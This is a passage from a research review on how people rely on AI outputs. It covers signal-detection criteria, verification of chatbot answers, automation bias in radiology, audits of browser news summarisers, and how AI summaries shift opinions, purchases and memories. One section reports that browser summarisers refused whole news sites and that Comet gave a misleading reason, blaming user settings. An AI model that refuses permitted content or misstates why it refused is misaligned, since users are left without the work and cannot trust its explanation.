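Most of the prevalence effect comes from a change in people's criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while their sensitivity showed no consistent change. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible results had usable data. Professionals such as radiologists did not differ reliably from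 novices.

Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shifted the other way and began to count more borderline items as targets. Users of a filter seldom get feedback on each item, so they may be less affected than people in many laboratory studies. But a user who accepts a wrong summary and suffers no obvious harm may take that as feedback that nothing was wrong.

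The effect also occurs in ordinary clinical work. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe of experts who read mammograms. The experts missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

People seem to adjust to how rare each kind of target is, as well as to how rare targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Someone using a summarising tool might likewise stay alert to a common error, such as a wrong date, but overlook a rare one, such as two swapped names.

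Unchanged sensitivity suggests that people could catch more errors if they had a reason to look harder. People miss some targets because they respond too quickly. They respond faster when targets are rare, and *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that they can correct many of the resulting misses if given the chance. But a 2009 study by Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found that this chance helped much less in harder searches, such as those through simulated baggage.

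Nearly all of this evidence comes from studies in which people looked at pictures. Finding a false sentence in a fluent summary often requires knowledge that the reader doesn't have, so her sensitivity (*d′*) may be close to zero. If it is zero, changing her criterion won't help, because she can catch more false sentences only by objecting equally often to true ones.

### Fewer errors noticed, fewer errors left

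By a simple count of errors, a better filter is usually no more dangerous than a worse one, even if users become less watchful as the filter improves. The prevalence effect can make the better filter seem more dangerous because it concerns that loss of watchfulness.

| In 1,000 outputs | Old filter | Better filter |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 20 |
| Share that users catch | 70% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 70 | 8 |
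| Errors that pass | 30 | 12 |

Users have become much worse at noticing errors, but fewer than half as many errors get past them. Even if they stopped checking altogether, only 20 would pass, compared with 30 before. A smaller improvement in the filter could have left users worse off. If the better filter had made 40 errors instead of 20, users would have needed to catch at least a quarter of them to let no more than 30 through.

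This reassurance depends on the errors being equally serious, and they may not be. Suppose each of the 30 errors that passed the old filter wasted ten minutes of its user's time, or 300 minutes in total. If the better filter removes the trivial mistakes and each of the 12 that remain wastes an hour, the total is 720 minutes.

The errors may also be biased in one direction. If the 30 that passed were equally likely to make a drug look better or worse than it is, they would roughly cancel out for someone reading about many drugs. If the 12 new ones all make drugs look better, that reader gets a more distorted picture from fewer errors. Millions of people using the same filter may all acquire the same mistaken belief, and then they can't correct one another.

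People may also use a better filter more often. Someone who relies on it for 3,000 outputs instead of 1,000 lets 36 errors pass, although some of these may replace errors she would have made herself. If she starts using it for medical questions after months of using it for recipes, each error also does more harm.

### Who checks a chatbot's answer

Chatbot users can check answers with a web search, just as people in the flight simulators could check the aid against the gauges. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested how people use web search for this. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones. One question asked which animals were the first non-primates shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins,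 and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants.

A button below the chatbot opened Google's results for the question, and participants could also use any other source. They earned a small bonus for accuracy. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened, which is more reliable than asking them afterwards.

Whether people checked depended far more on the person than on the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none, and only 54 for some. Yet when the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking under certain conditions. Some of them may have used other chatbots or AI summaries selectively, which the website count excludes. But many people who thought they checked selectively seem to have been following a habit.

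Participants were no more likely to open a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. This supports premise 2, that fluent output gives few clues, at least for questions like these. Participants were somewhat more likely to check when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, but that belief poorly predicted whether it had made a mistake. The next table, converted from the researchers' statistical models, shows how the odds of a correct answer changed with each one-standard-deviation increase in a belief or trait.

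| Increase in | Odds when the chatbot was right | Odds when the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | × 1.7 | × 0.7 |
| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | × 0.2 | × 2.5 |
| Feeling of familiarity with the topic | × 1.4 | × 0.6 |
| Knowledge of AI and chatbots | × 0.9 (not significant) | × 1.5 |

The first three rows look like differences in criterion. People who doubted the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. Only knowledge of AI and chatbots helped people reject wrong answers without clearly leading them to reject more right ones, as higher sensitivity would. The evidence is modest, since the overall gain in accuracy fell just short of statistical significance.

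Trust was also the best predictor of who didn't check. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open a website, and more likely to ask the chatbot that had given the answer more questions. Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, though they treat it as an attitude people brought with them. Someone who had looked up three answers and found them wrong would presumably report less trust, so low trust may have been a result of checking as well as a cause of it.

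Checking websites did not make people more accurate, and the choice of questions probably explains much of this. The researchers chose questions on which web sources conflict, and used the most common misleading search result as the chatbot's wrong answer. A participant who looked up the mirror question could easily find a page that credited elephants. Checking a shop's opening hours on its own website would work much better.

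People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, and the researchers suggest checking with a second tool. Their data support this only weakly, because a given person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual. People who use several tools may be more accurate for other reasons.

The chatbot's manner had a smaller effect. For about half of the participants, it was warm, using emojis and opening with a compliment on the question. These participants agreed with its wrong answers more often, though their accuracy was not significantly lower. Only seven participants mentioned its warmth when they explained their decisions.

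Participants opened at least one other page on almost two-thirds of the questions. Ordinary users probably check less, because these participants had agreed to install tracking software, had a search button in front of them and earned money for being right. Yazan and colleagues also describe a medical question-answering study by Kim and colleagues (2024), in which people with access to AI checked other sources significantly less than people without it, and did worse. This supports premise 3 more directly than surveys of people's habits can. Spatharioti and colleagues similarly found that users of an AI search tool tended to accept its first answer.

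### Wrong suggestions in medicine

Doctors have more knowledge to draw on than most chatbot users, and more reason to be careful. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

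| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the unfiltered source, the mammogram, each time without having to click. Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong. The table doesn't show how the radiologists did without suggestions, so part of the gap between right and wrong suggestions is the benefit of good advice. Also, 30% of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, and radiologists might have behaved differently with a product they had used for a year.

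Another simulation, with 223 healthcare professionals, does compare AI advice with a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that correct AI support raised the chance of an accurate decision tenfold, while incorrect support pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. The tenfold figure is probably an odds ratio, because accuracy that starts above 10% can't rise tenfold. The review also reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

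Evidence from working clinics is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot assisted with real consultations. To test whether doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments, the researchers compared their notes with those of doctors working without it. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The doctors apparently kept to their own reasoning. But the comparison covers the notes as a whole, so it could easily miss the occasional doctor who accepted a wrong suggestion.

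Some health systems now use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, which a clinician can edit, send or ignore. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in live pilots, and nearly all drafts needed editing before clinicians sent them. These clinicians weren't accepting everything the software wrote, but the figures don't show how many errors remained in the drafts they sent. The prevalence effect also suggests that clinicians will read less carefully as the drafts improve.

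### When skipping the check is reasonable

A person who doesn't check may have decided, quite sensibly, that it isn't worth the time. Let *e* be the chance that an output is wrong, *q* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from acting on it and *C* the verification cost. Checking is worthwhile when

*e* × *q* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a search answer gives a shop's opening hours, such answers are wrong 5% of the time, a two-minute check would catch 90% of the errors, and a wasted trip takes 30 minutes. The check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.9 × 30 = 1.35 minutes but takes 2, so it is better to skip it. At an error rate of 10%, it would save 2.7 minutes and be worth doing. An error in the dose of a medicine is so much more harmful that checking is worthwhile even when errors are very rare.

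The same reasoning applies to the prevalence effect. If a missed error and a false alarm are equally costly, the best criterion for a reader is

*c* = ln[(1 − *e*) / *e*] / *d′*

For the reader with a *d′* of 2, the best criterion is 0 when half of the sentences are false, and she catches 84% of the false ones. When 2% are false, the best criterion rises to 1.95, and she catches only 17%. Ignoring most errors is the right policy in that case, because with a lower criterion she would waste too much effort on true sentences. If a missed error does 49 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best criterion returns to 0, even with only 2% false. A high miss rate is therefore evidence of a mistake only when misses do enough harm.

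Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, raised a similar objection to research on complacency. An operator with three tasks can't watch one of them all the time, so even an ideal operator will miss some failures. To show complacency, an experimenter has to show that people looked less often than they should have. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants may have been right to concentrate on the manual tasks. Outside the laboratory, less checking doesn't always lead to worse results. Yazan and colleagues describe a search experiment by Kaiser and colleagues (2025) in which people using ChatGPT visited fewer websites than people using Google and did no worse.

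This reply explains a good deal of unchecked reliance, but not all of it. Skitka's students only had to glance at gauges they knew were always right, yet many still followed the aid. The radiologists had the image on the screen. Checking took little effort in these cases, though judging a mammogram independently does take some.

A rational user also needs a fair estimate of *e*, and someone who never checks can't get one from her own experience. In the shop example, she should check only if the error rate is above about 7.4%. If she skips every check because she believes the rate is 5%, she won't find out that it is really 15%. An occasional random check is therefore more useful than the formula implies, because she also learns from it whether to check in future.

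The person who decides whether to check may not be the one harmed by an error. A doctor who sends a draft without reading it closely saves two minutes, but the patient suffers if the dose is wrong. Someone who shares a false summary with 500 followers has little reason to weigh the harm to them against the time she would spend checking it. Skipping the check can therefore be reasonable for the user but harmful overall.

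### Distrusting a good aid

The opposite of automation bias is disuse, the human-factors term for ignoring an aid that would have helped. False alarms are a common cause. A tool that marks fabricated quotations in news articles might catch 99% of them and wrongly mark 5% of genuine ones. If only one quotation in a thousand is fabricated, then among 100,000 quotations the tool marks 99 fabricated ones and 4,995 genuine ones, so about 98% of its marks are wrong. Readers will soon ignore the marks, including the few that are right. A stricter threshold would miss more fabrications, but people might pay attention to the marks that remained.

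Yazan and colleagues found a similar problem on a small scale. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot often rejected a correct answer. The researchers also count always checking, and always preferring web search, as signs of underreliance. Preferring web search whatever it turns up may well be a mistake, but checking every answer was reasonable in their experiment because the chatbot was wrong half the time. If a chatbot were wrong once in 200 answers, spending two minutes checking each answer would take over six hours per error.

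The clinicians who ignored four-fifths of the AI drafts may have judged them correctly. *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (Patient Care Online, 2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, in which drafts often missed the clinical context and could add to doctors' editing work. Ignoring a draft is good trust calibration when correcting it takes longer than writing a reply. But clinicians who gave up on the drafts early may not notice if the drafts improve, just as users who never check a filter may not notice when it gets worse.

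## What summaries change and whether readers notice

The benefit of checking a summary against its source depends on how the two differ. Some differences are mistakes in single sentences, which a reader could find by opening the article. Others are tendencies that show up only across hundreds of summaries, so a reader could carefully compare one summary with its article and see nothing wrong.

### How much of a summary its source supports

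Xia and colleagues audited the summarisers built into the web browsers Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. In early 2026, they had each browser summarise the same 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets (five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning), which produced 41,331 summaries. A language model then split each summary into sentences and compared them with the article. Its verdicts matched those of human checkers for 94% of 880 sampled sentences.

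On average, the article fully supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something the article neither confirmed nor ruled out.

| Browser | Sentences supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Summaries with every sentence supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 25.3% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 42.1% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% | 12.1% |

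Edge had the highest average, but Comet was more likely to produce a summary with no faults. In all three browsers, most summaries contained at least one sentence the article did not fully support.

Most of the faults were small. In 90 summaries that a person read closely, 163 sentences weren't fully supported by the article. Nearly a third of these credited a statement or action to the wrong people, often because the summariser had merged two sentences. If a mayor predicts a strike and a union leader predicts a long one, the summary may attribute the prediction of a long strike to both. Others exaggerated, as when an article said that Donald Trump had made few attempts to reconcile with his rival Nikki Haley and the summary said he had made none. Some sentences weren't really wrong, because the summariser had added correct background or picked up a fact from elsewhere on the page. Only 9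 of the 163 contained an invented claim, but each was in a different summary, so one summary in ten had one.

Faults like these give a reader few clues. A sentence in which two people predict a long strike reads as naturally as one in which only the union leader does. Xia and colleagues also found a more extreme case, in which Chrome sometimes returned what looked like a valid summary although a CAPTCHA, a test to keep out automated visitors, was blocking the page. An ordinary user would at least have seen the CAPTCHA, but the language model screening for failures missed these summaries, and the researchers caught them by checking screenshots. In the first round of collection, they removed 484 of Chrome's 14,212 summaries for this reason.

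A 2025 audit by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had worse results. Journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. The task partly explains the difference, since an assistant has to find its own sources while a browser summarises the article that is already open. The news audit also counted whole answers, while Xia and colleagues counted sentences. They found faults in 17% of sentences, but nearly three-quarters of the summaries had at least one fault, so "83% accurate" does not mean that 83% of summaries are free of mistakes. Most of those faults were too minor to count as significant problems.

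Xu and colleagues similarly checked Google's AI Overviews against the pages each one cited. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support. The cited pages did not address 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7% and contradicted one another on 1.4%. For example, one Overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to its sources, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. The average Overview contained 13 claims, of which about 1.4 were unsupported. Some of the unsupported claims were probably true, since a claim can be correct even if none of the cited pages mentions it.

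Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in Overviews were, on average, more credible than the other results on the first page. But a site's credibility had almost no correlation (0.045) with whether it supported the claims. A reader who only notices that a link goes to a respected newspaper therefore learns almost nothing about whether the newspaper supports the answer.

Oumi, an AI company, tested Google's AI Overviews for The New York Times and found that the answers had become more accurate, but the linked pages supported fewer of them. Google disputed the test's method. If the result is right, people who never check get more correct answers, but people who do check will more often open a link and not find the claim there. They then can't tell whether the answer is wrong or is correct but came from another source, so they have to keep searching.

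### What the accuracy figures miss

Both audits checked the sentences in each summary against the article, so they measured filter commissions but couldn't count filter omissions. A summary of a drug trial could leave out the fact that the trial excluded people over 65 and still score 100%, as long as the article supported every sentence in the summary.

Xia and colleagues saw some effects of omission when they studied how summaries change the emotion of articles. Summaries were usually calmer than their articles. Of the articles that expressed anger, 56.1% had a less angry summary. But 11.7% of the articles that expressed no fear had a summary that expressed it. The researchers read a sample of these and found that the summariser had usually kept the threat or criticism and dropped the qualifications around it. One article spent 20 paragraphs on a proposal to send Americans "DOGE dividend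 checks", with background, calculations and quotations from both sides. Its summaries opened by stating flatly that the payments were almost certainly not going to happen. A reader who searched the article for that claim would find it and might check no further.

Users can see when a browser refuses to summarise a page, but they may not learn why. The researchers had meant to include the right-wing site Breitbart and the financial site ZeroHedge, but the browsers consistently refused to summarise their pages. Comet's message for Breitbart cited the user's or organisation's settings as the reason, although the articles were accessible. A user who believed this message would check her settings rather than suspect a rule in the filter.

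### Softer politics, unevenly softened

The summaries were also neutral more often than the articles. A language model rated each text as favourable, neutral or critical towards each of the main American parties. More than 95% of the neutral articles received neutral summaries, and so did many of the slanted ones. The table shows the rates, averaged over the three browsers.

| Articles that were | Number | Share with a more neutral summary |
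|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Republicans | 835 | 41.2% |
| Critical of Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% |
| Favourable to Democrats | 752 | 34.9% |
| Critical of Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% |

All three browsers softened praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them. The difference was largest in Edge (53% against 24%) and smallest in Comet (31% against 20%). The browsers softened praise and criticism of Democrats at almost the same rate.

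To find out why, Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles alongside their summaries, and they attribute the pattern mainly to the articles themselves. Praise often consists of a flattering emphasis or a one-sided choice of quotations, which is easily lost when a text is shortened. Criticism is more often the substance of the article, so a faithful summary has to keep it. This would explain why praise softens more than criticism. The researchers suggest that the gap appears only for Republicans because articles critical of them tended to be about nothing else. Criticism of Democrats was often a side theme in an article praising Republicans, where a summariser could easily play it down. Of the articles critical of Democrats, 27% also favoured Republicans, while 14% of those critical of Republicans also favoured Democrats.

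This account is based on only twenty articles, and the researchers think it explains only part of the pattern. Edge may also have a bias of its own. It usually introduced its text as a "clear, concise summary", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6% of the articles favourable to Republicans and 1.9% of those favourable to Democrats, as if the pro-Republican articles needed more correction.

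Uneven softening doesn't necessarily tilt the news as a whole. The sample had five times as many articles critical of Republicans as favourable to them, so softening 22.6% of the critical articles changed about 950, while softening 41.2% of the favourable ones changed about 340. The next table uses the researchers' counts to show one measure of overall balance, the share of favourable texts minus the share of critical ones.

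| Favourable minus critical | Articles | Edge | Comet | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | −24.4 points | −21.1 | −20.7 | −19.9 |
| Democrats | −10.0 points | −5.9 | −6.9 | −7.1 |
| Difference between the parties | 14.4 points | 15.2 | 13.8 | 12.8 |

The summaries were less negative about both parties than the articles were, and the difference between the parties hardly changed. By this measure, someone who read all the summaries would get about the same balance as someone who read all the articles. The effect could be much larger for people who read more narrowly. Someone who uses Edge and reads mostly articles that favour Republicans will see more than half of those articles in neutral form.

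She might welcome that, but softening can also remove a useful clue. Xia and colleagues mention the argument that a journalist's framing and tone help show where the journalist stands. Suppose an article calls a tax plan "reckless" and quotes only its opponents. Readers can use that word as a clue that the article is one-sided. A summary that drops "reckless" but keeps the opponents' points sounds neutral, although its selection of facts is just as one-sided.

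### Why a reader of single summaries can't see the pattern

Readers can't tell from a neutral summary alone whether the article was neutral or the summariser made it so. Xia and colleagues' figures imply that about one in seven of the Edge summaries that were neutral about Republicans came from an article that wasn't.

Opening the article would reveal that the summariser had softened it. It wouldn't reveal that the summariser softens one side's articles more often, because that is a fact about two rates and the reader has seen one case. To compare the rates, she would have to read many articles of both kinds alongside their summaries. The usual formula for the number she needs of each kind is

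*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates of softening, and 1.96 and 0.84 give her an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the standard 5% significance level. With rates of 41.2% and 22.6%, *n* is about 95 articles of each kind. Only 6% of the articles in the sample were favourable to Republicans, so to collect 95 of them she would have to go through nearly 1,600 political articles, which would take more than five months at ten a day. For Comet, where the difference is smaller, she would need about 240 of each kind and nearly 4,000 articles in total.

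The reader would also have to judge the slant of every text consistently, which is difficult for someone with political views of her own. Even if she found a difference, she wouldn't know whether it came from the summariser or from the way people write about the two parties. A researcher with a few thousand summaries can investigate this, and so could the browser makers, who can run their own summarisers on as many articles as they like.

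### How summaries shift opinions

An undetected slant does more harm if it changes what readers think. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested whether slanted summaries do this by showing 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Four-fifths of the participants also saw an AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms. A language model had written the summary from the same results, so it added no information. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

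Participants' attitudes shifted towards the summary they read. On a six-point scale, where higher numbers are more favourable, they averaged 3.43 without a summary, 3.81 after a summary of the benefits and 3.05 after a summary of the harms. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. Someone who weighed all twelve results equally would have reached the same opinion with or without the summary, so participants apparently gave extra weight to the results it repeated. This is a little like selection neglect, although here the results that the summary left out were on the same page.

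Summaries of harms also shifted what people said they would do and which policies they supported, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either. A summary's position mattered less than whether there was one at all, since moving it from the middle of the page to the top slightly strengthened its effect on attitudes but had no clear effect on intentions or policy views.

At the end, the researchers asked participants whether the page had contained an AI summary, and 387 of them, about a fifth, answered wrongly, including some who remembered a summary that wasn't there. Of the 1,608 participants whose page had a summary, 1,214 said they had noticed and read it. The other quarter missed it, skipped it or took it for something else. The label was small, and one participant later wrote that they had answered "no" by mistake because they had been concentrating on other parts of the page.

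The summaries influenced people even when they knew a machine had written the text. When the researchers left out the 387 participants who didn't know this, the effect on attitudes was slightly larger. Participants who trusted AI more tended to be more easily persuaded, as did those who knew little about the topic when the summary was about benefits.

The experiment didn't test whether participants noticed that the summary was one-sided, which matters more for calibration. One hint is that people who read a summary of only the benefits trusted it about as much as people who read one of only the harms. Both groups might have objected if they had compared the summary with the mixed results below it, but nobody measured how much they would have trusted a balanced summary.

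These summaries were also more slanted than most real ones. The researchers instructed the model to take a side, whereas the browsers in Xia and colleagues' audit usually made articles less partisan. Participants saw a single page, couldn't click on the results and gave their opinions straight away. The experiment therefore shows what a one-sided summary can do, but gives little evidence of how large an effect ordinary search summaries have.

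A balanced summary can mislead people too. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries led people to think that polarised social media discussions were balanced. A summary could cause this error even if it reports each side accurately. If 90 people attack a proposal and 10 defend it, a summary with one sentence for each side makes opinion look evenly divided.

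### Summaries of product reviews

Shopping sites such as Amazon now put an AI summary above their customers' reviews. Alessa and colleagues (2025) tested how such summaries affect purchases. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, people who read positive summaries said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases, compared with 52.3% for people who read the original reviews. Because the comparison used positive summaries, it shows that a favourable summary can make people more willing to buy a product, but not that AI summaries in general do.

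Wang and colleagues compared positive and negative summaries. They asked 278 Americans to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants first read Amazon's description of a product and rated it on a five-point scale. Half then read an AI summary, rated the product again, read four customer reviews and gave a final rating. The other half read the reviews before the summary. The researchers took Amazon's real summaries and reversed the judgements by hand, so that an autofocus described as fast in one version was slow in the other. The reviews were real, and either all positive or all negative.

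The table shows how many points on the scale the summary moved people's attitudes in the direction it leaned. The figures are calculated from the researchers' statistical model for a participant with an average earlier rating.

| Summary | Before the reviews | After the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Negative | 1.5 | 0.6 |

A negative summary that came first shifted people's opinions by 1.5 points on a scale that spans four points. Positive summaries had a much smaller effect. One reason could be that the seller's description had already given people a good opinion of the product, so they learned little from the praise.

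The summary had much more influence when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two disagreed, the reviews had more influence. This is encouraging because it means people do correct a first impression from a summary once they read what customers wrote. But participants had to see the reviews, while a shopper can stop after the summary. Amazon puts the summary first, which gives it the most influence and makes it easiest to stop before the reviews.

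Xu, Dash and colleagues, by contrast, found only a small effect of placement. In their experiment the summary and the results were on one page, so participants could read them in any order. Wang and colleagues controlled what people read first and made them commit to a rating before they saw the rest. Their participants also had reason to distrust the summary when it contradicted reviews they had just read. A real shopping page probably falls between these two setups.

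### Influence that readers don't recognise

Wang and colleagues also asked participants to rank the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. Participants usually put the reviews first. The researchers compared these rankings with how much the summary and the reviews had each changed the person's ratings. In about two-thirds of cases, whichever had changed the ratings more was also ranked higher. In about 28%, participants ranked the reviews higher even though the summary had changed their ratings more, and the reverse happened in only about 5%. The researchers conclude that people underestimate how much summaries influence them.

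This is plausible, but the measure may exaggerate the effect. Suppose a negative summary lowers a woman's rating of the camera from 4 to 2, and four angry reviews then confirm it. Her rating stays at 2, so by this measure the reviews had no influence. She may still be right to call them more helpful, because they gave her evidence for an opinion she had taken on trust. Whatever someone reads first has more opportunity to change her rating. Half of the participants saw the summary first, and when the sources agreed, the second one often changed nothing. The researchers also hadn't planned this analysis in advance.

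A cleaner test would ask people directly how much the summary had changed their minds, and compare their ratings with those of people who never saw it. If people said it had made no difference, but their ratings differed clearly from the other group's, that would be good evidence that it had influenced them without their noticing. Wang and colleagues' data do suggest that people have some insight into what influences them, since they tended to rank a source higher when it had changed their rating more. The correlation was modest, at a little over 0.2.

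If people do underrate the influence of summaries, telling them to be sceptical of AI may not help much, because someone who thinks she has ignored a summary has no reason to correct for it. Many of these participants were already sceptical, and one wrote, "I listen to people over AI." Wang and colleagues suggest making people aware of how far a summary has moved them, for example by showing them afterwards which source changed their rating.

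When people don't recognise that something has influenced them, their confidence can stay high while their accuracy falls, which makes them poorly calibrated. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with the help of an AI assistant. In one round, the researchers instructed the assistant to give some participants wrong but believable answers. Accuracy dropped by up to 32% while confidence stayed the same, so overconfidence grew by as much as accuracy fell. The assistant was wrong far more often than a normal product would be, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about everyday use. The steady confidence is more informative, because participants could have noticed that something had changed and their ratings suggest that most of them didn't.

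### When a summary contradicts what someone saw

Some people who read a summary already know the unfiltered source. A manager may read AI notes of a meeting she attended, or a police officer may read a report that software drafted from his own body camera footage. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, note that police increasingly use AI to write incident reports. These readers should be the best at spotting mistakes because they can compare the summary with their memory without going back to the source, but only if reading the summary doesn't change that memory.

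Misleading information that people receive after an event can change what they report about it. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes the founding experiments. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. People gave higher speeds when the question said the cars had "smashed" into each other than when it used a milder verb like "hit". A week later, those who had heard "smashed" were also more likely to remember broken glass, although there wasn't any in the film.

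In 1978, Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed people slides of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction. Some participants then received false information that described a stop sign in the slides as a yield sign, or the reverse. They later did worse at recognising what they had seen, especially if the false information came just before the test instead of straight after the slides. By then the memory had presumably faded, while the false detail was fresh. People often read summaries after a similar delay, since they tend to read meeting notes when they need to remember the meeting.

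Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested whether AI summaries have this effect. They first looked for mistakes in the summaries. According to SmarterArticles, they used two 25-second animated clips of a red car hitting a pedestrian. The clips were nearly identical, but one had a stop sign and the other a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised each clip five times, and 19 of the 20 summaries left out the collision.

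On average the summaries also omitted about half of the central details, and 60% of them added things that weren't in the clip, such as extra pedestrians and vehicles. This is a very poor result, but it comes from only two clips and one prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small, older model. The prompt also asked for at least 300 words about 25 seconds of video, which may have led to padding. Summaries from better models may well mention the collision.

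In the second part, 331 people watched one of the clips and came back one or two days later to read a summary of it. They then answered twelve two-option questions, including one about the sign. After an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign. After a misleading one, 44.8% did, which is worse than guessing. Participants still remembered the clip in general, since 96.6% correctly recalled whether it was day or night.

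The researchers planted the misleading details by editing AI-written summaries so that people who had seen a stop sign read about a yield sign, and vice versa. The experiment therefore shows how one plausible false detail can affect people's answers, but it doesn't show that the models' own mistakes have the same effect. Some of them probably don't, because someone who watched a car hit a pedestrian is likely to notice if the summary leaves out the collision. A prosecutor who never saw the video would have no memory of it to compare with the summary.

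### How much memory the misleading summary replaced

The 39-point gap between the two groups includes both the harm done by the misleading summary and any help from the accurate one, which presumably named the right sign for people who had forgotten it. To separate the two effects, suppose that a share *s* of participants answered from the summary, a share *m* answered correctly from their own memory and a share *g* guessed, with guesses right half the time.

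after an accurate summary: *s* + *m* + *g*/2 = 83.6%

after a misleading summary: *m* + *g*/2 = 44.8%

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *s* = 38.8%. Since the three shares add up to 100%, *g* is 32.8% and *m* is 28.4%. So on this model, about two in five participants gave whichever answer the summary suggested.

We don't know how those people would have answered without a summary. If all of them would have remembered the sign, 83.6% of participants would have been right, so the misleading summary lowered accuracy by 39 points by replacing correct memories. If all of them had forgotten the sign and would have guessed, 64.2% would have been right, so the summary lowered accuracy by 19 points by filling a gap in memory with something false. Testing a group that read no summary, or a summary that didn't mention the sign, would help distinguish these cases.

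Both cases make errors harder to notice. A witness who doesn't remember the sign can say so, and a court will treat her answer with caution. But if she reads a report that mentions a yield sign and then sincerely remembers one, her memory seems to confirm the report, even though the report produced it. Comparing her memory with the report then no longer exposes the mistake.

According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶 喬治城大學研究示警法律應用風險* (2026), the effect was the same whether or not participants had been told that a machine wrote the summary, and it didn't depend on how much they trusted AI. In the results for opinions, by contrast, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. Perhaps trust matters when people decide whether to accept an argument, but much less when they absorb a detail, such as a road sign, without deciding whether to believe it.

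An earlier experiment found a weaker effect of misleading summaries. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* reports that people who read a misleading summary had slightly more false memories than the control group, but the difference could have been chance. People who talked to a misleading chatbot had clearly more. Conversation may have a stronger effect than text because people take part in it and repeat the false detail in their own words. The summary result doesn't contradict Sim and colleagues, since one experiment can miss a small, real effect, but it is a reason not to expect a 39-point gap every time.

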